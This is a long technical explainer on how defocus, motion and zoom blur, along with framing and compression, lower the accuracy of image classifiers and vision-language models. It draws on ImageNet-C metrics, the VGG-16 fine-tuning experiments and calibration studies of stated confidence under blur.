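# How blur, zoom and backgrounds in photographs cause image classifiers to make mistakes

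## How a photograph becomes a label, and how mistakes are measured

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns the name of the object in it, chosen from a list of classes such as "whippet", "teapot" or "park bench". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks. A training procedure adjusts millions of numbers inside the network until its outputs match the labels on a large set of example pictures, so nobody has to write rules for recognising a whippet. These networks are very accurate on photographs that resemble the examples, but they do worse when the focus, framing or surroundings change or the camera moves, even though the object is still the same.

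A property like this, which changes the pixels but not the correct label, is a nuisance factor. If a photograph is so blurred that a person can't see the dog in it either, it makes little sense to call the classifier's answer a mistake. With less blur than that, the correct label is still "dog", and a classifier that changes its answer is wrong.

### From the scene to the file

Suppose someone in a park photographs a running whippet with a phone. The lens can bring only one distance into exact focus, and light from a point nearer or farther away spreads into a small disc in the image. If the lens focuses on the trees in the background, the dog looks soft. The depth of field is the range of distances over which things still look sharp, and a wider aperture (the opening that admits the light) makes it shallower. Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues (2021), in *Mobile Computational Photography*,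 point out that a phone's small aperture blurs the background very little, which is why most phones now offer to blur it in software. A blurred background can therefore come from the lens or from software.

The shutter then controls how long the sensor gathers light, and anything that moves during that time leaves a smear. A shaking hand smears the whole frame, but when a dog runs past, the smear is mostly limited to the dog. Many phones have a stabiliser that counteracts hand shake, though often not completely, and it doesn't correct for the dog's movement. In dim light, most phones can't widen the aperture because it is fixed, so the camera can only lengthen the exposure, which risks more smearing, or amplify the signal, which also amplifies the noise.

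Cameras alter even photographs that nobody would call degraded. The sensor records only red, green or blue at each pixel. A dedicated chip estimates the two missing colours from neighbouring pixels, so two thirds of the colour values in the finished picture are interpolated, as Delbracio and colleagues note. The chip also removes noise, and if it removes too much the photograph looks blurred. Sharpening has the opposite effect, and *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) describes it as a boost to the high-frequency components of the image. Spatial frequency measures how finely brightness varies across a picture, in cycles per pixel, so high frequencies carry fine detail such as the texture of a coat. Phones often merge a burst of frames into one, and frames that do not line up can leave ghosts along the edges of anything that moved. Digital zoom crops the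 picture and enlarges what remains.

The last step is compression, usually to a JPEG file. JPEG saves space partly by exploiting the fact that most photographs contain little high-frequency information, as *Reconfiguring the Imaging Pipeline for Computer Vision* (2017) notes. The decoded file is a grid of numbers, usually arranged as height by width by three colour channels, with each value between 0 and 255 (Birchfield, *Introduction to Computer Vision*, 2026). The grid does not mark which numbers belong to the whippet and which to the grass.

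Then the owner decides whether to post the picture, so the photographs that researchers can collect are mostly ones that somebody thought worth showing.

### From the file to the label

Most classifiers take a square input of fixed size. The usual procedure at test time is to resize the picture and keep a square from its middle, called the centre crop. This crop may cut off the head of a whippet near the edge of the picture. The dog's apparent size, meaning its size in pixels after these steps, depends on how far away the photographer stood and how much the resizing shrank the image. The crop also keeps whatever background lies around the dog.

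Most of the classifiers discussed below use one of two network designs. The first, the convolutional network, slides small filters across the image, using the same filter at every position, and later layers combine the responses of earlier ones into larger patterns. This design builds in the assumptions that nearby pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. The convolutional networks most often used for comparison are AlexNet (2012) and ResNet (2015). A number after the name, as in ResNet-50, is the number of layers.

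*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which drops most of those assumptions. The standard version cuts an image into patches 16 pixels on a side, so a 224 by 224 pixel image gives 196 patches. It turns each patch into a list of numbers, then uses a mechanism called self-attention to pass information between all the patches. The network has to learn from data how the patches relate in space. When trained on about 1.3 million images, it was a few percentage points less accurate than ResNets of similar size, and with 14 to 300 million it matched or beat them. Neither design has a step that separates the object from its background, so a dog and the grass around it go through the same computation.

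At the end, the network produces one score per class, and a standard function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The class with the highest probability becomes the label. For example, the whippet photograph might yield 0.46 for "whippet" and 0.41 for "Italian greyhound" (invented figures). A slight loss of detail could reverse their order and change the label, even though the probabilities had hardly moved.

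Most experiments on this subject use one collection of photographs, ImageNet. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the version that became standard in 2012, which has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images, which researchers hold back for testing. The pictures came from Flickr and search engines. To find whippets, the collectors searched for "whippet", "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound", and translated such queries into other languages. They then paid online workers to confirm that each picture contained the object. The labels are fairly accurate, with 5 errors in a hand check of 1,500 test images. In the average class, the object takes up 35.8% of the image area, and the rest is background or other objects.

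Each picture has exactly one label, however, so if the whippet is running past a park bench and the picture is labelled "park bench", the answer "whippet" counts as a mistake. Partly for this reason, researchers report two figures. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images whose correct label is the model's first guess, and top-5 accuracy is the share whose correct label is among its first five guesses. Each error rate is 100% minus the corresponding accuracy.

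CLIP labels photographs differently, as a vision-language model, which learns from images paired with text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million pairs from the internet and trained two networks together, one for images and one for text. Each network turns its input into a list of numbers. For each batch of N pairs, training makes the two lists more similar for the N true pairings and less similar for the N² − N false ones. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with the written names of the classes and returns the closest match. It matched the original ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet without using any of ImageNet's training images. CLIP's image network is a ResNet or a vision transformer, so it still receives the photograph as a resized square, background included.

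### Ordinary changes and deliberate attacks

A distribution shift is a difference between the images a model was trained on and the images people use it on. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) uses a narrower idea, covariate shift, in which P(X), the frequency of each kind of picture, changes while P(Y|X), the correct label for a given picture, does not. Blur fits this definition well, because dogs are blurred more often in phone photos taken at dusk than in ImageNet, but the correct label is still "dog". Shift depends on both sets of images, so the same blurred photo can be unusual for one model and ordinary for another whose training set included thousands like it.

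Robustness under such shifts is a different quantity from robustness against an attacker. In an adversarial attack somebody computes a tiny change to the pixels for the express purpose of fooling one particular network. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, set the two side by side. Write f for the classifier, x for an image, y for its correct label and c for a degradation such as fog or blur, drawn from a collection C in proportion to how often it occurs in the world. Then

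corruption robustness = the average, over c in C, of P( f(c(x)) = y )

adversarial robustness = the minimum, over all changes δ smaller than a budget b, of P( f(x + δ) = y )

A classifier's accuracy on altered photographs can be measured as an average over many alterations or as a minimum, under the worst alteration an attacker could choose. For blur, zoom and backgrounds, the average is usually what matters, because these rarely take the form that would most confuse a given network. A chance shake of the photographer's hand, for example, isn't aimed at the network's weaknesses. A model can have a respectable average even if an attacker can make it fail at will.

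### ImageNet-C and its scores

To estimate that average, Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C by applying 15 computer-generated degradations to the ImageNet validation images: three kinds of noise; four kinds of blur (defocus, frosted-glass, motion and zoom); snow, frost and fog; and changes of brightness and contrast, elastic warping, pixelation and JPEG compression. Each comes in five strengths, which makes 75 altered versions of the validation set. Zoom blur is the smear outward from the centre that results when the camera moves towards an object during the exposure. The 15 degradations do not include ordinary zoom, which changes the framing without any smear, or changes of background.

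The same photograph exists with and without the degradation and its label is known, so any new mistake comes from the alteration. This control is slightly imperfect because ImageNet-C stores its images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so every image also has a little compression added to its main degradation. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the 15 degradations, since the aim is to measure how a model handles degradations it has not seen before.

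Some degradations are harder than others. AlexNet gets 81.9% of images wrong under fog, averaged over the five strengths, and 56.5% under changed brightness. To put them on a common scale, the benchmark divides each model's errors by AlexNet's. With E₁ to E₅ for the model's top-1 error rates at the five strengths of one degradation, and A₁ to A₅ for AlexNet's,

corruption error = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)

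Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100% by construction. The mean over all 15 degradations is the mean corruption error, or mCE. Here is an example with invented error rates at the five strengths:

| Strength | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 2.75 |
| AlexNet | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 3.97 |

The corruption error is 2.75 / 3.97, or 69%. That looks like a clear improvement on AlexNet, but some of it has nothing to do with the degradation, because the model may simply make fewer mistakes on everything. The relative corruption error removes this head start by subtracting each network's error on clean images, E₀ and A₀, at every strength:

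relative corruption error = [(E₁ − E₀) + … + (E₅ − E₀)] / [(A₁ − A₀) + … + (A₅ − A₀)]

If the model has ResNet-50's actual clean error of 0.239, and AlexNet has its actual clean error of 0.435, the numerator becomes 2.75 − 5 × 0.239 = 1.555 and the denominator becomes 3.97 − 5 × 0.435 = 1.795. The ratio is then 87%, so most of the model's apparent advantage over AlexNet disappears.

(The formula as printed in the paper lacks the inner brackets, so one could take it to subtract the clean error only once. The published results rule that out. For JPEG compression they give ResNet-50 a relative error of 132%, which the paper's other figures reproduce only with a subtraction at each strength; a single subtraction would give about 81%.)

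The JPEG result also shows how much the two scores can differ. ResNet-50's ordinary corruption error for JPEG is 77%, because it gets about 47% of the compressed images wrong and AlexNet gets 61% wrong. But ResNet-50 gets only 24% of the original images wrong, compared with AlexNet's 43.5%, so compression raised ResNet-50's error rate by about 23 percentage points and AlexNet's by about 17. ResNet-50 is still the better choice for compressed pictures, but it does not tolerate compression better than AlexNet does. Over all 15 degradations, ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7% and a mean relative error of 105.0%, and Hendrycks and Dietterich inferred that robustness in itself had barely changed between AlexNet and ResNet.

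I would not treat the relative score as the truer of the two, though.

Error rates cannot exceed 100%, so AlexNet's can rise by at most 56.5 points above its rate on clean images, and ResNet-50's by 76.1. If a degradation made both networks misclassify every image, their corruption errors would be equal, but ResNet-50's relative error would be 135%. The relative error can also make a useless model look good. A model that misclassifies 90% of clean images and 92% of degraded ones would have a relative error of 6% and a corruption error of 116%, measured against the invented AlexNet figures above. A model can also improve on both scores, as ResNeXt-101, a larger descendant of ResNet, did in the same 2019 tests, with an mCE of 62.2% and a mean relative error of 80.1%.

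A third measure, flip probability, leaves correctness aside and asks how steady the answers are. For this Hendrycks and Dietterich made a companion set, ImageNet-P, of short sequences of more than 30 frames. Each begins with a validation image and changes it very slightly from frame to frame, for instance by sliding it one pixel sideways or by altering its scale. For m sequences of n frames each,

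flip probability = (number of neighbouring frames with different top-1 labels) / (m × (n − 1))

If the label changes three times in a sequence of 31 frames, the flip probability is 3/30, or 10%. For noise, where the frames do not follow on from one another, each frame is compared with the clean first frame instead. The formula does not use the correct label, so a model that gave every image the same label would score zero, the best possible result. When only the scale varied, ResNet-18's label changed between 15.6% of neighbouring frames and AlexNet's between 23.5%.

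This kind of steadiness is also different from resistance to attack. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested a defence called adversarial logit pairing, which attackers had already got around, and found that it still cut the average flip probability of a network that classifies small images by 41%.

All of these scores depend on which images the model was trained on. For a network trained only on ImageNet, the blur and noise in ImageNet-C were mostly new. Li and colleagues argue that this no longer holds for models trained on pictures collected in bulk from the web. They searched LAION, a public collection of that type, for the names of the ImageNet-C degradations and easily found similar images. By a standard measure of distance between image collections, ImageNet-C was also closer to LAION (about 40) than was a set of deliberately strange distortions they had designed (about 70). This shows that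 the training data of such models includes blurred pictures, but not how much those pictures contribute to the models' robustness. A web-trained model with a low corruption error is still useful for labelling blurred photographs, but the low error is weak evidence that the model would cope with a degradation absent from its training data.

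## How defocus, motion and zoom blur lead to wrong labels

Blur spreads the light from each point of a scene over several pixels, so each pixel ends up holding a mixture of light from neighbouring points. The pattern into which a single point spreads is the blur kernel. If the kernel is the same everywhere in the picture, the blurred image is a convolution of the sharp image with the kernel, meaning that every blurred value is a weighted average of sharp values nearby. With S for the sharp image, K for the kernel and B for the result,

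B(x, y) = the sum, over all u and v, of K(u, v) × S(x − u, y − v)

The weights in K add up to one, so the picture as a whole gets neither brighter nor darker.

Blur weakens edges and can completely erase fine stripes in a classifier's input. For example, averaging every four neighbouring pixels in a row turns the sharp edge 0 0 0 0 100 100 100 100 into a ramp of 0, 25, 50, 75, 100. A filter in a network's first layer that subtracts each pixel from the next gives 100 at the sharp edge, but only 25 at each of the four steps in the ramp. The same averaging turns the stripes 0 0 100 100 0 0 100 100 into flat grey, because any four neighbours average 50, and the filter then gives zero everywhere.

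### The shapes of blur

The defocus kernel is an image of the lens aperture, usually a disk, and it grows with the object's distance from the plane of focus. Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016), in *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, simulated defocus with disks of constant value, although real lenses give less regular shapes. ImageNet-C also uses a disk for defocus, based on the adapted copy of its code in the Python library yamle.

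Steady motion blurs each point into a straight line whose length is the distance the image moved across the sensor while the shutter was open. A shaking hand blurs it into a wandering path, brighter where the camera moved slowly. Sayed and Brostow (2020), in *Improved Handling of Motion Blur in Online Object Detection*, simulate this path. At each step, a random push changes the camera's velocity and a restoring pull draws the camera back towards its starting point, with an occasional sudden jerk. They shorten the path to imitate a shorter exposure. They point out that ImageNet-C's motion blur uses only straight lines, so it leaves out most of the effects of an unsteady hand.

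Applying one blur kernel to the whole frame is a simplification, because a running whippet and the trees behind it usually blur differently. Vasiljevic and colleagues kept the blur uniform to make it easier to analyse.

No single kernel can describe zoom blur, because the length and direction of the smear vary across the picture. If the picture grows by 10% during the exposure, a point at the exact centre stays where it is. A point 20 pixels from the centre moves out to 22 and leaves a 2-pixel smear, and a point 112 pixels out, at the edge of a 224-pixel square, leaves a smear of about 11 pixels. In general, if the picture grows by a factor m, a point at distance d from the centre leaves a smear of length (m − 1) × d, pointing away from the centre. The middle of the frame, where photographers often put the subject, is therefore blurred least. A program can imitate zoom blur by averaging a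 series of slightly enlarged copies of the picture.

### Which details disappear

The stripes in the example vanished because their period, the distance from one light stripe to the next, matched the length of the blur. The same thing happens with every kernel of this kind, and spatial frequency makes it exact. A pattern that repeats every p pixels has a frequency f of 1/p cycles per pixel, and blur multiplies its contrast by a factor that depends on f. For an ideal disk of radius r and a straight line of length L, the factors are

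disk: 2 J₁(2πfr) / (2πfr)

line: sin(πfL) / (πfL), for detail that varies along the line

where J₁ is a standard wave-like function, the Bessel function of order one. It first reaches zero when 2πfr is about 3.83, which is the same as f = 0.61/r. A disk of radius 4 pixels therefore first cancels detail at 0.61/4 = 0.15 cycles per pixel, a period of 6.6 pixels. Here is the contrast that the formula leaves at other periods:

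| Period of the stripes, in pixels | Contrast left by a disk of radius 4 |
|---|---|
| 20 | 82% |
| 10 | 39% |
| 6.6 | 0% |
| 5 | 13%, with light and dark exchanged |

The last row shows that beyond the first zero, fine stripes reappear faintly with light and dark reversed. Defocus can therefore add faint false detail to a picture as well as remove real detail.

Horizontal motion blur 8 pixels long cancels left-to-right patterns that repeat every 8 pixels, the longest period it can cancel. It erases the vertical bars of a fence if they are spaced 8 pixels apart, but leaves the horizontal rails sharp, however thin they are. Sayed and Brostow suspect that this difference between directions causes a separate difficulty for convolutional networks, which normally process textures at many sizes but with the same proportions in both directions.

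Blur weakens the responses of filters that detect fine detail, such as the texture of a coat or the rim of an ear, but hardly changes the responses of those that detect the large outline. Later layers still combine these responses in proportions that suit sharp pictures, so classes that depend on fine detail lose more of their score than classes that depend on coarse shape. If two classes had similar scores to begin with, as "whippet" and "Italian greyhound" did in the earlier example, their order can reverse, leading to a wrong label.

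### How far VGG-16's accuracy falls

Vasiljevic and colleagues measured the size of the effect on VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional network that was then a standard choice. They resized the ImageNet validation images so that the shorter side was 384 pixels, blurred them, and then resized them again to the scale (the length of the shorter side in pixels) used for the network's input. Blurring the images at a common size made a given kernel equally severe for all of them. To simulate camera shake, they generated 100 random paths, each fitting within a square of 17 by 17 pixels, and applied one to each image.

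The network had trained on largely sharp photographs. Its top-5 accuracy, in per cent, came out as follows:

| Blur, in pixels at scale 384 | Scale 128 | Scale 256 | Scale 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.07 | 90.88 | 90.76 |
| Defocus, radius 2 | 74.83 | 88.06 | 85.43 |
| Defocus, radius 4 | 68.48 | 81.48 | 66.86 |
| Defocus, radius 6 | 61.03 | 72.69 | 40.64 |
| Defocus, radius 8 | 53.34 | 60.97 | 22.52 |
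| Horizontal motion, length 8 | 70.73 | 83.32 | 71.50 |
| Vertical motion, length 8 | 70.75 | 82.51 | 69.20 |
| Camera shake | 58.91 | 69.02 | 44.77 |
| Gaussian, σ = 4 | 56.34 | 62.38 | 19.76 |
| Gaussian, σ = 8 | 30.15 | 17.39 | 3.41 |

At scale 256, accuracy falls by 9 points at a blur radius of 4 and by 30 points at a radius of 8. In one example photograph, a radius of 8 moved the correct class from first place to sixth, just outside the top five. A ResNet, tested as a check, started slightly higher and fell similarly, from 92.89% to 66.14%.

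The exact shape of a round kernel seems to matter little. A Gaussian kernel has weights that fade smoothly from the centre, with σ measuring their spread, and unlike a disk it never cancels any frequency completely. A disk of radius 8 has the same spread as a Gaussian with σ = 4. VGG-16's accuracy with these two kernels is 60.97% and 62.38%, so most of the loss came from the width of the blur and very little from the frequencies that the disk cancels.

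In the table, scales 256 and 512 give nearly the same accuracy on sharp pictures. At a blur radius of 8, however, accuracy falls from 60.97% at scale 256 to 22.52% at scale 512. Enlarging the picture removes nothing from it, but it widens the blur that the network receives. A radius of 8 pixels at scale 384 becomes 5.3 pixels at scale 256 and 10.7 at scale 512.

Blur of radius 8 at scale 256 and blur of radius 4 at scale 512 both reach VGG-16 as disks of 5.3 pixels, and the accuracies are 60.97% and 66.86%. The object is twice as large in the second case, so far more of its detail survives relative to its size, yet accuracy is only about 6 points higher. For VGG-16, the width of the blur in input pixels therefore mattered more than how much of the object a viewer could still make out.

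Shrinking the picture does not always help, however. At scale 128, accuracy drops even on sharp images, probably because objects become smaller than those in the training pictures. Scale 128 gives the best accuracy only under the widest kernel, the Gaussian with σ = 8. Averaging the outputs at scales 256 and 512 gave the best result on sharp images, 92.17%, but only 51.40% at radius 8, because the output at 512 made the average worse.

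### Missing information or unfamiliar pictures

Such a fall has several possible causes. Blur may remove the information needed to name the object, the network's design may be unable to handle blur, or the network may have been trained on too few blurred pictures. Vasiljevic and colleagues tested these explanations by fine-tuning, which means briefly continuing a finished network's training on new examples. They kept VGG-16's design unchanged and ran three more passes through ImageNet's training images, some sharp and some blurred. This extra training could not help much if the information were missing or the design were at fault.

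Top-5 accuracy at scale 256, again in per cent, depended on the mixture:

| Test images | Original network | Tuned on sharp and defocused (radii 2, 4, 6, 8) | Tuned on radius 8 only | Tuned on sharp and camera shake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 90.88 | 90.59 | 16.10 | 90.56 |
| Defocus, radius 4 | 81.48 | 89.44 | 67.03 | 87.79 |
| Defocus, radius 8 | 60.97 | 87.01 | 88.43 | 82.36 |
| Camera shake | 69.02 | 80.78 | 60.52 | 88.84 |
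| Horizontal motion, length 8 | 83.32 | 80.66 | 28.02 | 88.52 |

Training on the mixture of sharp and defocused pictures raised accuracy at radius 8 from 60.97% to 87.01%, recovering 26 of the 30 points lost to defocus, and lowered accuracy on sharp images by 0.29 points. So most of the loss came from the classifier's unfamiliarity with defocused pictures, and missing information can account for only a few points at this strength.

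A second experiment, on 10,000 of the images, supports the same conclusion. The network was left unchanged, and a program sharpened the blurred pictures using the true blur kernel. Accuracy rose from 61.57% on the blurred versions to 87.00% on the restored ones. A program can't restore detail that left no trace in the blurred file, except by drawing on general knowledge of what photographs look like, so most of what VGG-16 needed must have survived the blur. Sharpening was much less practical than fine-tuning, because it took about four minutes per image on a graphics processor and relied on the exact blur kernel, which nobody knows for an ordinary photograph.

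Top-5 accuracy is a loose measure, though, because a whippet still counts as correctly classified if the network ranks it third, behind two other slender dogs. Fine distinctions depend most on detail, so top-1 accuracy might show that more of the loss is permanent. The fine-tuning also didn't cover the widest Gaussian kernel, and a wide enough kernel turns any picture an even grey. Semantic segmentation is a more demanding task, because the network must assign a class to every pixel, and smeared outlines are hard to place exactly even after training on blurred images. In the segmentation tests, defocus of radius 8 reduced a score for the overlap between predicted and true regions from 70.0% to 23.1%, and fine-tuning raised it only to 43.0%.

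Training on one kind of blur can also improve accuracy on a second kind and reduce it on a third. Training on sharp and defocused pictures raised accuracy under camera shake by nearly 12 points, but lowered it on horizontal motion blur from 83.32% to 80.66%. Camera-shake training raised accuracy on horizontal motion blur to 88.52%. The researchers' explanation is that defocus blur, which is shaped like a disk, weakens fine detail equally in all directions, whereas motion blur, which is shaped like a line, weakens it in one. The paths of camera shake run in many directions and some are nearly straight, so training on them probably prepares a network for both cases.

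Vasiljevic and colleagues report a fair amount of generalisation between types of blur, while Hendrycks and Dietterich cite the same experiments as evidence that fine-tuning on one type is not enough for the others. Both readings fit the table, because how well a network generalises depends on which blur it was trained on. The network trained only on radius 8 shows the risk of using a single blur most clearly. It scored 88.43% on that blur, the best figure in the row, but only 16.10% on sharp photographs, because it had specialised in one blur kernel.

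The fine-tuned network's internal features partly show how it tolerates blur. An example photograph was compared with a version blurred at radius 8 by counting the differences in which features were active at each position. In the original network, the two versions differed at every depth checked. In the fine-tuned network, they still differed in the early layers but largely agreed near the end. The early layers see only small patches, which may be too small to tell a blurred edge from a naturally soft one. One photograph is weak evidence for a general account, but the result is consistent with the accuracy figures.

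Fine-tuning did not remove the disadvantage of large inputs either. A network tuned and tested at scale 512 reached 81.54% accuracy at blur radius 8, compared with 87.01% at scale 256. It also lost almost three points on sharp images.

### The blur scores in ImageNet-C

ImageNet-C allows a comparison across more networks. These are the corruption errors that Hendrycks and Dietterich report for its four blurs, all for networks trained only on clean ImageNet pictures:

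| Network | Defocus | Motion | Zoom blur | Frosted glass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| VGG-19 | 89 | 90 | 90 | 98 |
| ResNet-18 | 84 | 87 | 89 | 91 |
| ResNet-50 | 75 | 78 | 80 | 89 |

The scores in the last row are relative to AlexNet's errors under the same blur, so they can't be used to rank the blurs by harm. Defocus has the best score and frosted glass the worst, but if AlexNet did unusually badly under defocus, ResNet-50 would get a good score there even if defocus hurt it more than zoom blur did.

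The row does show how much of ResNet-50's lead remains under blur. Its error rate is 55% of AlexNet's on clean images. The ratio is higher under every kind of blur, and most of the lead disappears under frosted glass, which displaces nearby pixels as well as smoothing them. Part of the rise is unavoidable, because the ratio of two error rates approaches 100% as both rates do. Still, the larger ResNet made fewer errors than the smaller one under all four blurs, though neither had trained on blurred copies.

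### People and networks

Hendrycks and Dietterich motivate their benchmark by contrasting classifiers with human vision, which they say is not much confused by snow, blur or pixelation. For blur, they rely on Dodge and Karam (2017), who compared people with convolutional networks on pictures degraded by noise or Gaussian blur. People did better, even after the networks had been fine-tuned on the same type of degradation.

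This is consistent with the recovery that Vasiljevic and colleagues found. They compared a fine-tuned network's accuracy on blurred pictures with its accuracy on sharp ones, whereas Dodge and Karam compared networks with people. A network can regain most of the accuracy it lost to blur and still be less accurate than people.

Geirhos and colleagues (2017) are often cited alongside them, but their experiments used noise and elastic distortion, so the results apply to blur only indirectly. According to Hendrycks and Dietterich, they found that training on one distortion did not carry over to others, and that people and networks made different errors. Later work by Geirhos and colleagues offers a reason for the different errors. As Erol (2026) recounts in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, networks rely heavily on texture, and blur removes the fine detail that makes up texture.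 An animal's outline remains visible under much more blur than the hairs of its coat.

The images a network is trained on may matter as much as the cues it uses. People constantly see blur, at the edge of the visual field and in anything out of focus, while ImageNet contains mostly sharp images. Jang and Tong tested this idea by training networks on a mixture of clear and blurred pictures. These networks matched human visual responses better than networks trained only on clear pictures.

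### Transformers and vision-language models

The results so far come from convolutional networks of the 2010s. Few studies directly compare these with vision transformers, which cut the picture into patches, on blurred pictures, and the most recent one uses microscope images. Kagiyama, Nagasaka and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Role of Foundation Models in Cell-Level Histopathological Image Analysis*, trained eight networks, including convolutional ones and a small transformer, to classify cells in images of 40 by 40 pixels, using 185,432 labelled cells from 303 tissue specimens. They also tried three large pretrained models. The designs tolerated Gaussian blur similarly well, and those that were more accurate on clean images did not tolerate it better. Images that small have little in common with photographs, so I give this result only modest weight.

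However, Erol cites a study by Tu and colleagues that tested 84 CLIP models under ten kinds of degradation and found that the design of the image network strongly affected how sensitive a model was to blur.

For current vision-language models, the broadest test is *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026). These models answer questions about a picture in words, whereas CLIP matches pictures with class names. The main comparison covers nine openly available models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, from the Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma families. Each answered 869 multiple-choice questions from MMBench, which tests everyday visual understanding, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which contains university-level problems. The researchers altered the pictures in 49 ways, mostly at three strengths.

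Of the five blurs in the set, zoom blur did the most damage on MMBench. At its highest strength it cost the nine models about 12 points on average, from clean accuracies between 85% and 91%. Defocus and plain motion blur were much milder. Neither appears among the five most harmful alterations for any of the nine models on MMBench, at any strength. For the InternVL models, motion blur cost 0.7 points at the lowest strength, 3.1 at the middle one and 7.3 at the highest. (With 869 questions, an accuracy of 88% is uncertain by about 2 points either way, so the smallest of these drops could easily be chance.)

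The comparison with VGG-16's 30 points is not a fair one, because choosing among a few written answers is easier than naming one of 1,000 classes, and the strengths of the blur differ as well. Many questions are also answerable without the picture. Saxena and colleagues correct for this by asking what share of the picture's benefit the blur removes:

relative corruption error = (clean accuracy − blurred accuracy) / (clean accuracy − accuracy with no picture)

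Despite its name, this quantity differs from the relative corruption error in ImageNet-C. On MMBench, removing the picture lowers the score by 46.7 points on average, and strong zoom blur removes about a quarter of that benefit. On MMMU-Pro, removing the picture lowers the score by only 11.9 points, but strong zoom blur removes 78% of that benefit, so a drop of only about nine points is most of what the picture contributed.

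Frosted glass had the oddest effect, doing less harm as its strength increased. At its lowest strength it lowered MMBench scores by 8.1 points, more than most other alterations did at their highest. For the Qwen models, the loss shrank from 7.0 points to 5.6 and then 4.1 as the strength rose. Saxena and colleagues suggest that displaced pixels disturb the image patches that transformers process. That could explain the size of the loss but not why it shrinks. Perhaps the stronger settings smooth away some of the disorder that the displacement creates, though nobody seems to have tested this.

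Two other experiments measured accuracy as blur increased. *The Illusion of Grounding* (2026) tested four vision-language models on 2,000 items and found that accuracy declined gently under moderate blur and fell sharply under heavy blur. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested seven increasing levels of Gaussian blur. The strongest level lowered accuracy by 22.8 and 28.4 points for two Qwen models and by 12.4 points for a LLaVA model.

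The second experiment also followed individual answers. Many stayed the same through all seven levels, even when object outlines had become indistinguishable, and these unchanged answers were mostly right. On RePOPE, a set of questions about whether a given object is in the picture, overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8%, not far above the 50% expected from random guessing on an even mix of yes and no. Among the unchanged answers, accuracy was 93.3%. The models could evidently answer these questions without the detail that blur removed, using coarse shapes and colours or the wording of the question. A good score on blurred pictures can therefore mean that a model is good at using the little information that remains, or that the questions could be answered with little information from the picture.

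Smaller tests can be misleading because of how they are designed. Erol applied Gaussian blur to 100 images and found that a model with 7 billion parameters and one with 500 million each lost 3 percentage points of accuracy. The test included only images that both models had answered correctly before the blur, so the set probably favours easy pictures. The 95% interval for the loss runs from 0 to 7 points, which is compatible with no effect. The blur was also weak, because cutting the kernel off at 5 by 5 pixels reduced its spread from a nominal σ of 2 pixels to about 1.3.

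### Whether confidence falls with accuracy

A wrong label does less harm if a low confidence comes with it, because a program can then ask for another photograph. VGG-16 behaved well in this respect. Vasiljevic and colleagues measured the entropy of its output, which is low when one class holds nearly all the probability and high when many classes share it:

entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p₁₀₀₀ ln p₁₀₀₀)

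At scale 256, average entropy rose from 1.18 on sharp images to 2.61 at defocus radius 4 and 3.80 at radius 8. Assuming natural logarithms, as in the formula, an even split among about three classes would give 1.18, and an even split among about 45 would give 3.80. After fine-tuning, average entropy at radius 8 was only 1.66, so confidence returned along with accuracy.

Vision-language models that reply in words have two kinds of confidence, which can behave very differently. A user can ask the model how confident it is, and it will write something like "90%". If the model's internals are open, a program can also read the probability the model assigned to each token (a word or piece of a word) in its answer.

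For many commercial systems, the only confidence available is what the model states in its answer. Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025), in *Know What You do not Know*, tested this stated confidence under five strengths of defocus blur on GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus, which newer models have since replaced. They used 36 easy questions, 29 hard ones and 13 counting tasks, and checked every answer by hand. On the easy questions, accuracy fell slightly under stronger blur, while stated confidence barely changed and stayed above accuracy throughout. On the hard ones, the gap between confidence and accuracy widened clearly as the blur increased. In one blurred version of a photograph of a bridge in Kyoto, Claude placed the bridge at Lake Como in Italy. Its stated confidence fell as the blur increased, but by too little.

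GPT-4V had the smallest gap of the three, but it also declined to answer easy questions about defocused pictures much more often. Since a refusal counted as neither right nor wrong, declining the hardest pictures would improve its accuracy and calibration. Declining may be the most helpful response for a user, but it makes the three models harder to compare.

*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) tested two models of about 2 billion parameters on 100 photographs of food, with four possible answers for each, and repeated the test under 18 degradations. Qwen2-VL's average stated confidence was between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition. The strongest motion blur lowered its accuracy only from 99% to 93%, so there was little reason for its stated confidence to fall under blur. In simulated low light, however, its accuracy fell to 22% while its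 stated confidence was still 0.87.

Ferdous measured how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, using the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Under the strongest motion blur, stated confidence scored 0.57 and average token probability scored 0.96. This comparison relies on only about seven wrong answers, since 93% of the 100 answers were right, and the 95% interval for stated confidence runs from 0.50 to 0.75.

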